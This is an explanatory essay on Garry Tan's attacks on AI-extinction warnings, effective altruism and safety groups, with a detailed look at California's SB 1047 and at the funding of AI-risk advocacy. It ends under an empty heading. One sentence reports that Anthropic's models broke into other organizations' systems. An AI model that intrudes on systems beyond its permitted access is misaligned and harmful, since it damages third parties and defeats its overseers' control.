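# Garry Tan's criticism of AI doom arguments, effective altruism and AI safety organizations

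## Who Garry Tan is and whom he criticizes

Garry Tan is the president and chief executive of Y Combinator (YC), a San Francisco accelerator that gives young companies money and coaching in return for shares. He has publicly criticized people who warn that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction, several organizations that campaign about that danger, and effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on it. He claims that these groups seek regulation that would hurt startups, that large sums of money sustain the fear of extinction, and that this fear leads to violence.

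### Investor, lobbyist and donor

Tan trained as an engineer at Stanford, was an early designer and engineering manager at the data company Palantir, and co-founded Posterous, a blogging service that Twitter later bought, according to his official Y Combinator biography, *Garry Tan*. He was a partner at Y Combinator from 2011 to 2015 and returned to run it in early 2023, according to Fortune's *Garry Tan*.

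YC makes its money from shares in the companies it funds. In a public interview on 22 May 2024, The Economic Club of Washington, D.C.'s *Executive Conversation*, Tan said that YC had accepted 260 companies from the last 27,000 applications, that each gets $500,000, and that 5 to 10 percent end up worth $1 billion or more. When he went through the program as a founder in 2008, YC paid $15,000 for 7 percent of a company. He recalled that YC put about $17,000 into Airbnb and held a stake worth more than $2 billion when Airbnb went public.

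That business now depends heavily on AI. In *Why YC went to DC*, Tan (2024) expected YC to fund more than 500 companies that year, almost all of them connected with AI. In an interview for Mixergy's *Garry Tan*, he credited AI with raising startups' weekly revenue growth during the program from 2–4 percent to 10–20 percent. A rule that made AI products more expensive to build, or that cut startups off from free models, would therefore cost YC money. YC also has ties to the largest AI laboratories. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, once held Tan's job, and Tan described OpenAI as a YC spin-out and Anthropic as the work of YC alumni.

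Tan could be right despite his financial interest. That interest is a good reason to check his claims about a bill against the bill's text, but it doesn't justify dismissing them unread. The same applies to claims by the safety groups whose funding he objects to.

Tan presents himself as the voice of "Little Tech", a name he and other investors use for startups as opposed to the largest technology companies. In Gazetteer SF's *Mr. Tan goes to Washington*, an article about his lobbying trip of April 2025, the media scholar David Karpf argued that Little Tech advocates borrow the language of antitrust to win deregulation, and that they really want the freedom to sell startups to Big Tech at a profit. Karpf's example came from a manifesto by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, not from Tan. Tan's own program includes measures that Apple and Google would strongly oppose, such as forced interoperability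 and limits on promoting their own products over rivals'. Lina Khan called him "a fierce advocate for little tech companies" in *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* (2024), a speech she gave as his guest. She then chaired the Federal Trade Commission and was taking action against the largest technology companies.

Tan is a political donor in San Francisco. He gave $100,000 to the campaign to recall Chesa Boudin, the city's progressive district attorney, and this year his political action committee worked against a local tax on companies with highly paid chief executives. These details come from Gazetteer SF's *Into the Garryverse*, an unfriendly profile whose writer has squabbled with Tan on X. Tan himself can be rough on X. In 2024 he apologized for telling seven progressive members of the city's Board of Supervisors to "die slow".

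### Garry's List and the question of authorship

In February 2026 Tan launched Garry's List, a political nonprofit and publication. It runs more than a dozen articles a month under his name, while he also runs an accelerator. Gazetteer SF put excerpts from five of them through three AI detectors. The results indicated a high likelihood that AI had written the copy, but also some human writing in most of it.

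Sam Singer, the spokesman for Garry's List, disputed the analysis. He said the site uses AI to find and make sense of large volumes of government records, and that its team directs and reviews every output. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since people can direct and review an article that a model drafts. Detectors also make mistakes, and Gazetteer SF did not identify the five articles, so the test can't establish whether AI wrote any particular one.

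Tan is responsible for the claims in these articles because they carry his name, but their wording is weaker evidence of how he talks. It is therefore safest to describe anything from the site as published "under Tan's name" and to distinguish it from what he told an audience in Washington.

### Extinction risk and the labels around it

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half put the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 10 percent or more.

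The worry is that companies may soon build systems far more capable than people, and that nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably do what people intend. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, conceded the second point in a September 2026 post: "We do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted in Newton, 2026, *The AI safety vibe shift*).

"Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, considers extinction the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like present conditions. Hubinger puts the risk at "more than 10 percent" within a decade. Critics also apply the label to people who put the risk at 10 percent, even though they think survival is much more likely.

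Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Effective altruists originally asked which charity saves the most lives per dollar. Many came to think AI could destroy humanity unless someone found a way to keep it following human instructions and values, and a good number took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to work on that problem.

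Critics use "decelerationist", or "decel", for someone who wants AI development slowed or stopped. The opposing movement is called "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a play on "effective altruism" (EA). It treats faster technological progress as a moral mission. Business Insider pointed out that many of its supporters are investors, founders and engineers who would profit from that progress. *Tech Strikes Back*, published in The New Atlantis, describes AI safety and EA as two of the movement's chief adversaries.

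A "doomer" believes AI could cause human extinction and a "decel" wants to slow its development, though people often use the words interchangeably. Hubinger fears extinction but still works at a company that builds AI. Someone else might want a slowdown to protect jobs, without thinking about extinction.

The quarrel between the camps became public in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* noted that two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had worked in the EA movement. The investor Marc Andreessen posted "E/acc!" that weekend, which Fortune (2023) took as a sign that he saw a fight between accelerationists and doomers. Andreessen's view does not show what Tan thought of the dismissal.

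### Funders, researchers, lobbyists and protesters

Tan's criticism tends to group together organizations that do different things. Some provide funding. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a leading funder of AI safety groups and gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn also funds AI safety groups.

Other organizations do research. METR, for instance, studies how AI models behave, and Anthropic hired it in September 2026 to investigate incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organizations' systems. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit with funding from Open Philanthropy, is harder to classify. Its head, Dan Hendrycks, also argued publicly for SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models.

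Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the same bill, wants legislation. Its slogan was "safe and equitable AI", and it had no plan to end AI development. PauseAI, by contrast, calls for a halt to developing the most powerful systems, and Stop AI has protested at OpenAI's offices.

These groups often disagree. When Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in 2026, safety advocates split over whether it was good enough, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. EA and the people who want to halt AI disagree even more. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that EA has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI, and that others should take the lead. If Williams is even half right, it is a mistake to assume that PauseAI protesters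 act on behalf of EA foundations.

### What Tan has said, and when

The earliest dated sign of Tan's position is the "e/acc" tag on his X profile. On 7 September 2023, The Irish Times (2023) reported that he and Andreessen had added it to their profiles. (The paper also wrongly called Tan a co-founder of YC.) The tag shows which side he is on, but little about his reasons.

Tan gave his fullest statement in the Economic Club interview of May 2024, and it was more moderate than the tag suggests. Asked about responsible AI, he said that "regulation is likely necessary". He supported the work of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology and thought large parts of President Biden's executive order on AI were probably on the right track. He praised Ian Hogarth, who then chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute. He also accepted that there are likely risks of bioterrorism and cyberattack.

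He objected to "some of the bills that we're seeing out of California", but did not name any. He feared that lawmakers, in trying to address "a sci-fi concern" that is not yet present, would concentrate power in the owners of a few dominant models, who could charge everyone else rent. He did regard other dangers of AI as near and real.

On 3 June 2024, in *Why YC went to DC*, Tan applied this to open-source AI, meaning models whose code anyone may use and change. He wrote that worries about bad actors getting hold of such models had "so far proven to be overblown". He saw a much greater danger in Congress giving in to lobbyists for the largest companies and passing rules that shut everyone else out of AI development. He blamed Big Tech for this danger and did not mention EA.

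Goldman (2024) reported on 15 July, in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that Tan had answered a list of the bill's EA-affiliated supporters with "EA just doing EA things".

In 2025, Tan's statements with known dates turned to antitrust. On 1 April he told a Senate subcommittee that Apple's control over its devices kept customers from using the best AI assistants, citing Siri as an example. *The New Octopus*, a later essay under his name, revisits that testimony and argues, without discussing extinction, that open-source competition should not be "regulated away".

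The sharpest text is *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, also published on Garry's List under Tan's name. It is undated, but it blames extinction warnings for an attack on Altman's home on 10 April 2026. It names PauseAI, Stop AI, the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety, Yudkowsky and Soares.

Tan's vocabulary in these statements is narrower than his reputation might suggest. "Doomer" appears in the 2026 essay, but none of the statements above use "decel" or "regulatory capture", the term for rules shaped by an interest that the rules then protect, such as large firms against small rivals. Tan came close to that idea in his June 2024 remark about Big Tech lobbying, and the 2026 essay uses the phrase "regulatory land grab". The Fortune article on SB 1047 does contain "regulatory capture", but the words are Goldman's. Only the five-word post mentions effective altruism.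 The 2026 essay criticizes doomers, their funders and the press without naming it.

### The attack on EA reaches the Trump administration

All of Tan's firmly dated statements come from before September 2026, when extinction risk became widely discussed. On 7 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew 159 million views, Newton reported, and Hubinger's reply agreeing with it drew another 41 million. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", according to Fortune (2026). On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing for a pause.

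A backlash against EA followed quickly. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), AI researcher Ben Goertzel called Coxon a long-time doomer who had chosen his timing with help from an EA network skilled at influencing the press. Goertzel conceded that Coxon's fear seemed sincere.

The government then began criticizing EA too. Mathur (2026) recounts in *P(doom)* that on 16 September an X account linked to the Department of War posted a picture of President Trump with the caption "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused EA of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, called its ideology "dangerous". The officials on record are all from the Pentagon, but Nolan and Forlini describe a campaign across the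 administration, which wanted to avoid AI regulation because it feared losing ground to China and unsettling the stock market. They interpret the attacks on EA as a way to discredit public anxiety about AI before it led to legislation.

EA was a convenient target. In a 2024 survey on the movement's own forum, 70 percent of members leaned left, and most were young, white, male and highly educated. It is unclear whether the attacks on EA worked. A *Politico* poll from about the same time found that 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. A single poll cannot show that the attacks backfired, but it suggests that the fear is not confined to a small movement.

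Tan and these officials have an opponent in common, but their aims overlap much less. Tan regards himself as a Democrat. The complaints of his that can be dated are about startups and market power, and from 2026 also about violence, while Hegseth's were about the armed forces. In May 2024 Tan told a Washington audience that most of a Democratic president's AI order was sound and that the problem was in Sacramento.

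## The claim that effective altruists seek rules that would hurt startups

Tan made this claim most bluntly in his 2024 post about the supporters of SB 1047, "EA just doing EA things". The list he was replying to included groups funded by Jaan Tallinn, but Goldman did not reproduce it, so it is uncertain which other groups were on it.

The legislature's records give a fair idea of which groups the claim could refer to. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, lists 39 supporters. Several are plainly AI safety groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Redwood Research, FAR AI, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and student groups at Harvard and MIT. Others have no obvious link to EA, such as the state council of the Service Employees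 International Union, the Latino Community Foundation and Chapman University. The list does not show who funds them.

The Center for AI Safety has the best-documented tie to EA money. The policy writer Dean Ball wrote in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that the center had received nearly $10 million in grants from Open Philanthropy by the time Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, asked it for help. The center then set up the Action Fund as a separate lobbying arm.

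Tan's five words don't mention startups, but he argued elsewhere that the bill would hurt them. According to GovTech's *Will California's Proposed AI Models Act Stifle Innovation?*, a reprinted San Francisco Chronicle report, he warned on X that the bill would have "an intense chilling effect for AI in California". About a month later, he invited Wiener to speak at Y Combinator and listened from the front row. When asked afterwards whether Wiener had persuaded him, Tan said he still thought the bill would make it harder for founders to build new AI tools.

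### What SB 1047 required

The final bill, archived by AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), applied to "covered models". A new model counted if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations costing more than $100 million. A fine-tuned model, meaning an existing model trained further on new data, counted if the original was a covered model and the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million.

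The developer of such a model had to protect it against theft, be able to shut down the copies it controlled, and write and publish a safety plan. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". This meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes, or comparably serious harm. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, it also had to hire an outside auditor every year.

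Three organizations sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action. The blogger Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, wrote on Astral Codex Ten in 2024 that the third was a "generic progressive nonprofit" outside the AI safety movement. It wanted CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others who can't afford their own, and the bill combined this with the other sponsors' proposals. "EA things" was therefore an incomplete description of what the sponsors wanted, since the bill also included a subsidy that startups could have used.

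The bill passed both houses comfortably, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024). His stated reason was nearly the opposite of Tan's. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also worried about curtailing innovation. Alexander thought the official reason was a pretext and listed Tan among the bill's influential Silicon Valley opponents, but gave no evidence that Tan did anything to bring about the veto.

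### The founders' letter and Wiener's reply

Y Combinator came out against the bill on 21 June 2024 with a letter signed by more than 140 AI startup founders, according to Politico's *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), though another outlet counted more than 130. YC's head of public policy, Luther Lowe, said the letter came together in under 48 hours and represented "the voice of 'Little Tech' in California". The founders wrote that the bill could "gravely harm California's ability to retain its AI talent".

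The founders' most alarming argument, in the letter quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*, was that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The bill would require developers to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that they had complied. The founders also feared that its vague definitions would cover ordinary software, that companies would leave the state, and that a required "kill switch" would hamper open-source AI.

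On 1 July, Wiener (2024) pointed out in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest mistake about what a model might do would not qualify. He thought developers could not avoid the bill by moving to Austin or Miami, because it applied to any developer doing business in California. He also noted that a recent amendment had made clear that the shutdown duty did not cover copies that had left the developer's possession, and that developers of every size could already be sued under ordinary injury law if their models caused harm.

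Wiener had the stronger argument on perjury and relocation but was less convincing on enforcement. He said the attorney general could sue only if a developer had neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs", but the committee's analysis two weeks earlier had also described remedies for an imminent threat to public safety. He conceded that the concern about the 10^26 threshold was understandable, and said founders who found particular wording unclear should propose something better. He said YC had been among the first organizations he consulted, in 2023, and had still not sent detailed suggestions.

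Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) replied in August that the bill would still hinder innovation and investment and create arbitrary obstacles for a competitive industry.

The bill changed in the founders' favor. The final version no longer mentions perjury in the clause on the annual statement of compliance. It also sets a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, while the version before the committee in June counted only computing operations. Some of the founders' complaints were therefore fairer when they signed the letter than when the bill reached Newsom.

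### Would the bill have covered a typical startup?

In 2024, a startup that downloaded a free, open model and spent $3 million adapting it to read medical records would not have been covered by the rules. The committee noted that the most advanced models at the time had used roughly a tenth of the computing power in the threshold. Since no open model was covered, no adaptation of one could be.

Now suppose a larger open model is trained with just over 10^26 operations, at a cost of just over $100 million. At that price a dollar buys about 10^18 operations, so the startup's $3 million buys 3 × 10^24, a tenth of the fine-tuning threshold. If computing became ten times cheaper, the same money would reach that threshold, but the startup's spending would still be well below the $10 million threshold. The startup would have to meet both thresholds to count as a developer, so in either case the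 bill would not have required it to write a safety plan or hire an auditor.

A startup that trained its own model from scratch for $60 million would also have been exempt. The bill would have covered a young company only if it spent $100 million on computing for a single model, which is 200 times the $500,000 that YC invests in each of its companies.

SB 1047 would therefore not have regulated most startups directly. But Tan's worry about founders building tools could still be valid, because startups depend on models that other companies release. Under the final bill, Meta would have had to consider how outsiders might modify a covered model, including by removing its safeguards, before giving it away. Cautious lawyers at Meta might have decided to keep the model private, and the startup with the medical records would then have lost its free starting point even though the bill didn't regulate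 it.

There was some basis for this fear. GovTech reported that Meta had said it would withhold future models from the European Union because of its rules. Wiener replied that SB 1047 was much narrower than the European law. The bill required "reasonable care", which the blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, described as the default in common law. The bill's definition of critical harm also excluded damage done with information that people could reasonably get elsewhere. Since the bill never took effect, nobody knows how Meta would have responded. Indirect harm to startups is plausible, and it is a much better argument than the one about prison.

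### Capture by companies and influence by a movement

Critics of AI regulation often conflate two accusations that need different evidence. One is regulatory capture by large companies. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the classic example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which the airlines came to control. In 40 years, the board never approved a new major long-distance airline, or "trunk carrier," which shielded the established airlines from would-be rivals.

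SB 1047 fits this pattern badly. A senator and three nonprofits proposed it. The direct cost would have fallen on the handful of companies able to spend $100 million on one model, and all other developers would have been exempt. An incumbent that wanted to keep out small rivals would more naturally ask for a license that every developer needs.

The bill could also have helped the giants in a subtler way, because compliance costs tend to be partly fixed. If a safety plan and an audit cost $2 million, say, that adds 2 percent to the cost of a $100 million model but only 0.2 percent to that of a $1 billion model. The burden would be heaviest for a newcomer just over the bill's threshold. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, told the committee that the bill would "entrench the largest incumbent players" by favoring existing models and the products built on them. Yacine Jernite of the open-source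 platform Hugging Face told Goldman that some covered models might come from public bodies, charities or coalitions of researchers, who would face the same duties with less money. These are reasonable objections to the design of the rule, but they concern perhaps a few dozen organizations, and YC's founders mostly build on other companies' models.

The other accusation is that a philanthropic movement wrote its beliefs into law. Ball argued at length that the Center for AI Safety had drafted the bill "in all but name", that Wiener's ties to EA went back years through housing campaigns that Open Philanthropy also funded, and that legislators heard mostly from doomers because few other people were working on AI policy when ChatGPT appeared. He also said that Dan Hendrycks, who leads the center, had a conflict of interest because he had co-founded a startup that might have sold compliance services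 under the law. After the publication Pirate Wires reported on the startup, Hendrycks announced that he would divest.

Many of the underlying facts are uncontested. Alexander cheerfully recalled that a former girlfriend had explained AI risk to a state senator after working out her pitch in the car, and he credited the three sponsors with many of the bill's specifics. But advocacy groups routinely help draft bills, and this one attracted support well beyond EA. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* quotes the sponsors' press release, which listed several unions, the National Organization for Women, more than 120 employees of leading AI companies, and startups including Imbue and Notion. Ball was friendlier after the bill was vetoed, calling the AI safety movement "a long-term friend" of people who want technological progress in a passage that Alexander quoted.

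Tan's 2024 post supports only the accusation about a movement, and his complaint about Big Tech lobbyists from the same summer supports only the one about companies. He does not claim in any of his dated statements that EA groups act on behalf of large AI firms.

### Why OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill

Alexander thought the companies' behavior proved that SB 1047 was not a plot by big AI companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, while Elon Musk's xAI supported it and Anthropic came to favor it after the legislature adopted its suggestions. Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and Meta said it would deter innovation, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024).

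This is strong evidence about who wanted the bill but weaker evidence about whom it would have helped, because a company can oppose a rule even if it would hurt its rivals more. Google might prefer no audits to audits that cost it little and a challenger a lot. It might also misjudge its interests, or worry that one state's law would encourage forty other states to pass their own.

A company can also oppose one bill and still seek favorable rules elsewhere. Sam Altman asked Congress to regulate AI in May 2023, which made many people suspicious, and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the following year. Someone who believes in regulatory capture could say that OpenAI wanted a federal system it could help design and did not want one designed by California. That explanation fits the facts, but it would mean that SB 1047 was an obstacle to capture and that Tan, in opposing the bill, was on OpenAI's side.

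Alexander's second test used the stock market. The day before the veto, prediction markets had given the bill a 33 percent chance of becoming law, so the veto should have lifted AI shares by about a third of the damage investors expected from the bill. Shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 percent on average, the same as the NASDAQ. Alexander added that even if the bill had threatened only startups, its defeat should have lifted shares in Nvidia, which sells them chips.

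The test gives good evidence against predictions that SB 1047 would wreck the AI industry, but little evidence about its effect on small companies. Their shares don't trade publicly, and their chip purchases may be too small a part of Nvidia's sales to noticeably move its share price in one day.

### The capture charge in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, the heads of leading AI companies were themselves calling for slower development, and writers with differing politics again suspected regulatory capture. The column in The Alpena News came from the right. On the left, Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thought President Trump was foolish to reject regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write it. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues from a libertarian position, the closest of the three to Tan's, that fear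 of superintelligence is producing decisions that make AI more consolidated and less transparent.

Alexander replied in October 2026 that the stories of a corporate plot were "clearly false". He argued that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, and cited the 2024 survey on extinction risk, whose respondents were mostly academics with no company affiliation. In the same survey, 72 percent wanted safety research to be given more priority. He also pointed to people who gave up money to warn about AI, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

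Alexander's other main argument is that warnings about AI are unlikely to be a marketing campaign, because they began before there was anything to sell. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, was debating the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when Amodei had no job in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he was already hoping that AI developers could be made to cooperate on safety.

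This is convincing evidence of sincerity, and some sceptics accept it. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, agreed that the insiders believe their warnings and that the warnings are more than marketing hype, but denied that their belief gives anyone else a reason to share it. A sincere person can still favor rules that suit his company. Amodei's record in 2013 can't show whether a slowdown that he helps to negotiate in 2026 would leave room for new competitors. The survey can't either, because a researcher who sees a 10 percent risk of catastrophe might support a licensing system, a tax, a treaty or none of them. Whether a particular proposal protects incumbents depends on who would pay for it and who would be exempt, as with SB 1047.

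Other critics make the opposite complaint, that EA is too close to the AI industry to restrain it. Williams argues this, and Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, goes further, calling Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and predicting that its sale of shares to the public would bring the movement billions of dollars. That description is loose, since Anthropic is a company with commercial investors and customers. But if EA donors do hold much of their wealth in Anthropic shares, they have a financial interest in how governments treat Anthropic's competitors, which makes it harder to distinguish the movement's influence from the company's.

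That would give Tan a stronger argument than the one he made in 2024, when the money he was mocking came from Tallinn and the bill's opponents included OpenAI, Google and Meta. But adopting all of it would be awkward for him, because Torres and Williams fear that EA will let the AI companies carry on, while Tan complains that EA's allies in Sacramento tried to obstruct them.

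## The claim that money keeps the fear of extinction alive

In a passage headed "Follow the Money", the 2026 essay published under Tan's name says that an "AI Existential Risk Ecosystem" has directed over $1 billion toward "AI existential risk advocacy". It adds that the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, received a single cryptocurrency donation worth over $660 million. The summary at the top of the essay describes an ideology "backed by billions", but the body and closing lines put the total at a little over $1 billion.

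Both figures have a real basis, but neither measures spending on advocacy.

### Where the $1 billion comes from

The essay cites no source for the figure, but it uses the same name for the ecosystem as Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and critic of "AI panic" who has been adding up the grants for years. In Techdirt's *2023*, a review of that year, she counted half a billion dollars from EA organizations since 2014. Most came from Open Philanthropy, and the rest from funders such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future Fund of the collapsed crypto exchange FTX. She used public grant databases and left out money for nearer-term problems such as privacy, disinformation and jobs.

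A later X post by her, saved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, shows how the figure rose from half a billion dollars to a billion. Two summaries of the data, one totaling $500 million and the other $883 million, both omitted FLI's $665 million. Adding it brought them to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, so she settled on "over $1 billion". If the essay took its figure from her, its two numbers overlap. The FLI gift makes up more than half of the lower total. Her count has since grown to $1.6 billion, the figure in Techdirt's *2024*.

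The essay also changes what the money was for. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, describes Weiss-Blatt's billion as money for efforts to "study or mitigate" existential risk. That covers computer scientists trying to make models follow instructions as well as lobbyists in Sacramento, and it is wrong to call the scientists' research advocacy. Open Philanthropy gave about $16.5 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley, according to *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Politico article from late 2023. In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy said its technical AI safety team spent roughly $25 million that year.

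Still, the share spent on advocacy may be large. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), rich donors from the tech industry have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade trying to persuade elite institutions that the danger is real. That is the best support for Tan's claim, but it fits poorly with the essay's description of donors "convincing a generation", because the audience was AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Safety groups turned to the general public only recently, and had little success until they began paying popular video creators. The campaign group ControlAI got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, and 1.6 million on a single paid collaboration.

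Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, estimates that philanthropy for climate risk was $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times as much as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety in 2024. At that rate, "billions" is a plausible total by 2026 for the whole field, including research, but not for advocacy alone.

### What happened to the $660 million

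The donor was Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In May 2021 he gave FLI a huge quantity of Shiba Inu, a volatile "memecoin" that he had apparently been given a few days earlier. The coins were worth $665 million at market prices. FLI had started that year with assets of about $2.4 million.

Someone selling an enormous holding of a volatile coin won't get the quoted price for all of it. FLI's revenue from all sources in 2021 was $549.5 million, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, so the gift can hardly have brought in more than that.

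The Future of Life Institute's net assets fell from $537 million to under $12 million in 2022. That year it gave $373 million to other charitable organizations, which it did not name in its summary accounts, lost $151 million on investments, and spent about $5 million on its own programs.

Some of the $373 million may still be unspent, in which case it hasn't yet been used to persuade anyone. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 record $45.2 million in grants from the Lightcone Foundation, a related nonprofit on whose board FLI's executive director sits. FLI says part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment, and it would make sense for a sister organization to hold it.

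FLI has spent much less directly on publicity than it received in the headline gift. Its 2025 accounts and earlier *Audited Financial Statements* show total spending of about $80 million from 2023 to 2025, including $8.6 million on marketing and communications. The marketing figure understates its advocacy, since policy staff appear under payroll and some grants may go to campaigners. Marketing spending also tripled in 2025, to $5.8 million. But even if all of FLI's own programs count as advocacy, they cost $32 million over the three years.

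The gift also fits poorly with Tan's argument about incentives. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, Buterin gave without conditions and has no role in FLI's decisions, FLI did little fundraising in 2025, and it takes no money from AI companies. Because it has an endowment, the institute has less need than most charities to raise money by keeping donors afraid.

### Would these groups publish good news?

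The essay argues that an organization whose funding depends on people believing in extinction does not publish "actually things look fine". Researchers might shade their findings to please a funder, or funders might choose people who were already worried. In the second case, the field would lean toward alarm even if everyone were honest.

If the claim is right, groups that take this money should rarely report reassuring results, and applicants should be tempted to present ordinary problems as catastrophic. There is some testimony that this happens. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher who had worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Politico that the center stressed how issues "could be characterized as catastrophic" to win Open Philanthropy grants. The center replied that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated its first grant from Open Philanthropy,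 which it said had not paid it to work on existential risks. Two other biosecurity researchers said they had seen little or no evidence that AI would significantly raise biological risks, but would not give their names because EA-linked groups fund their organizations. If their fear was justified, some reassuring findings were going unpublished.

But funded groups have also published reassuring findings. The RAND Corporation, a think tank, received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. In January 2024, its researchers reported no statistically significant difference between the plans for a mock biological attack that teams made with a chatbot and those made with the internet alone. The evaluator METR concluded in August 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk through the routes it examined. A member of Open Philanthropy's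 AI policy team has written that the organization has funded hundreds of people who disagree with basic premises of its work on catastrophic risk, including some who doubt that AI poses such a risk.

These cases refute the essay's flat statement that such groups don't publish reassuring findings, but such findings could still be rarer or more hedged than they would be under other funders. Reporting that today's model is safe is unlikely to threaten an evaluator's funding if its donors are worried about the next one. Testing whether funding has this weaker effect would require comparing how researchers with and without it judge the same evidence.

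In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on "propaganda money" from what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to Roytburg, Sacks's evidence was that 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 percent in the United States. The two countries differ in many ways besides Open Philanthropy's grants, so the comparison is very weak evidence for his claim. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, pointed out that most people's worries about AI are about cheating, bias and lost jobs. If donors had manufactured American distrust, one would expect more of it to be about extinction, the concern they funded.

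### What a motive can prove

Suppose the incentive is as strong as Tan thinks. It still wouldn't make the warnings false.

In an example with invented numbers, a reader starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that a certain AI system is dangerous. A group that needs alarmed donors might sound the alarm 95 percent of the time if the system is dangerous and 90 percent of the time if it is safe. Its warning should raise the reader's estimate only to about 10.5 percent. If a more careful group is just as likely to warn of real danger but sounds the alarm only 20 percent of the time when the system is safe, its warning should raise the estimate to about 35 percent. A motive to exaggerate makes a warning weaker evidence of danger but doesn't make it evidence of safety, so the warning should never lower the reader's estimate below 10 percent.

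The sensible response is to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect source, such as the survey of mostly academic AI researchers described earlier, though an academic can have an EA grant too. By the same reasoning, reassurance from a safety group is more credible than reassurance from a company selling the model.

### Who pays now

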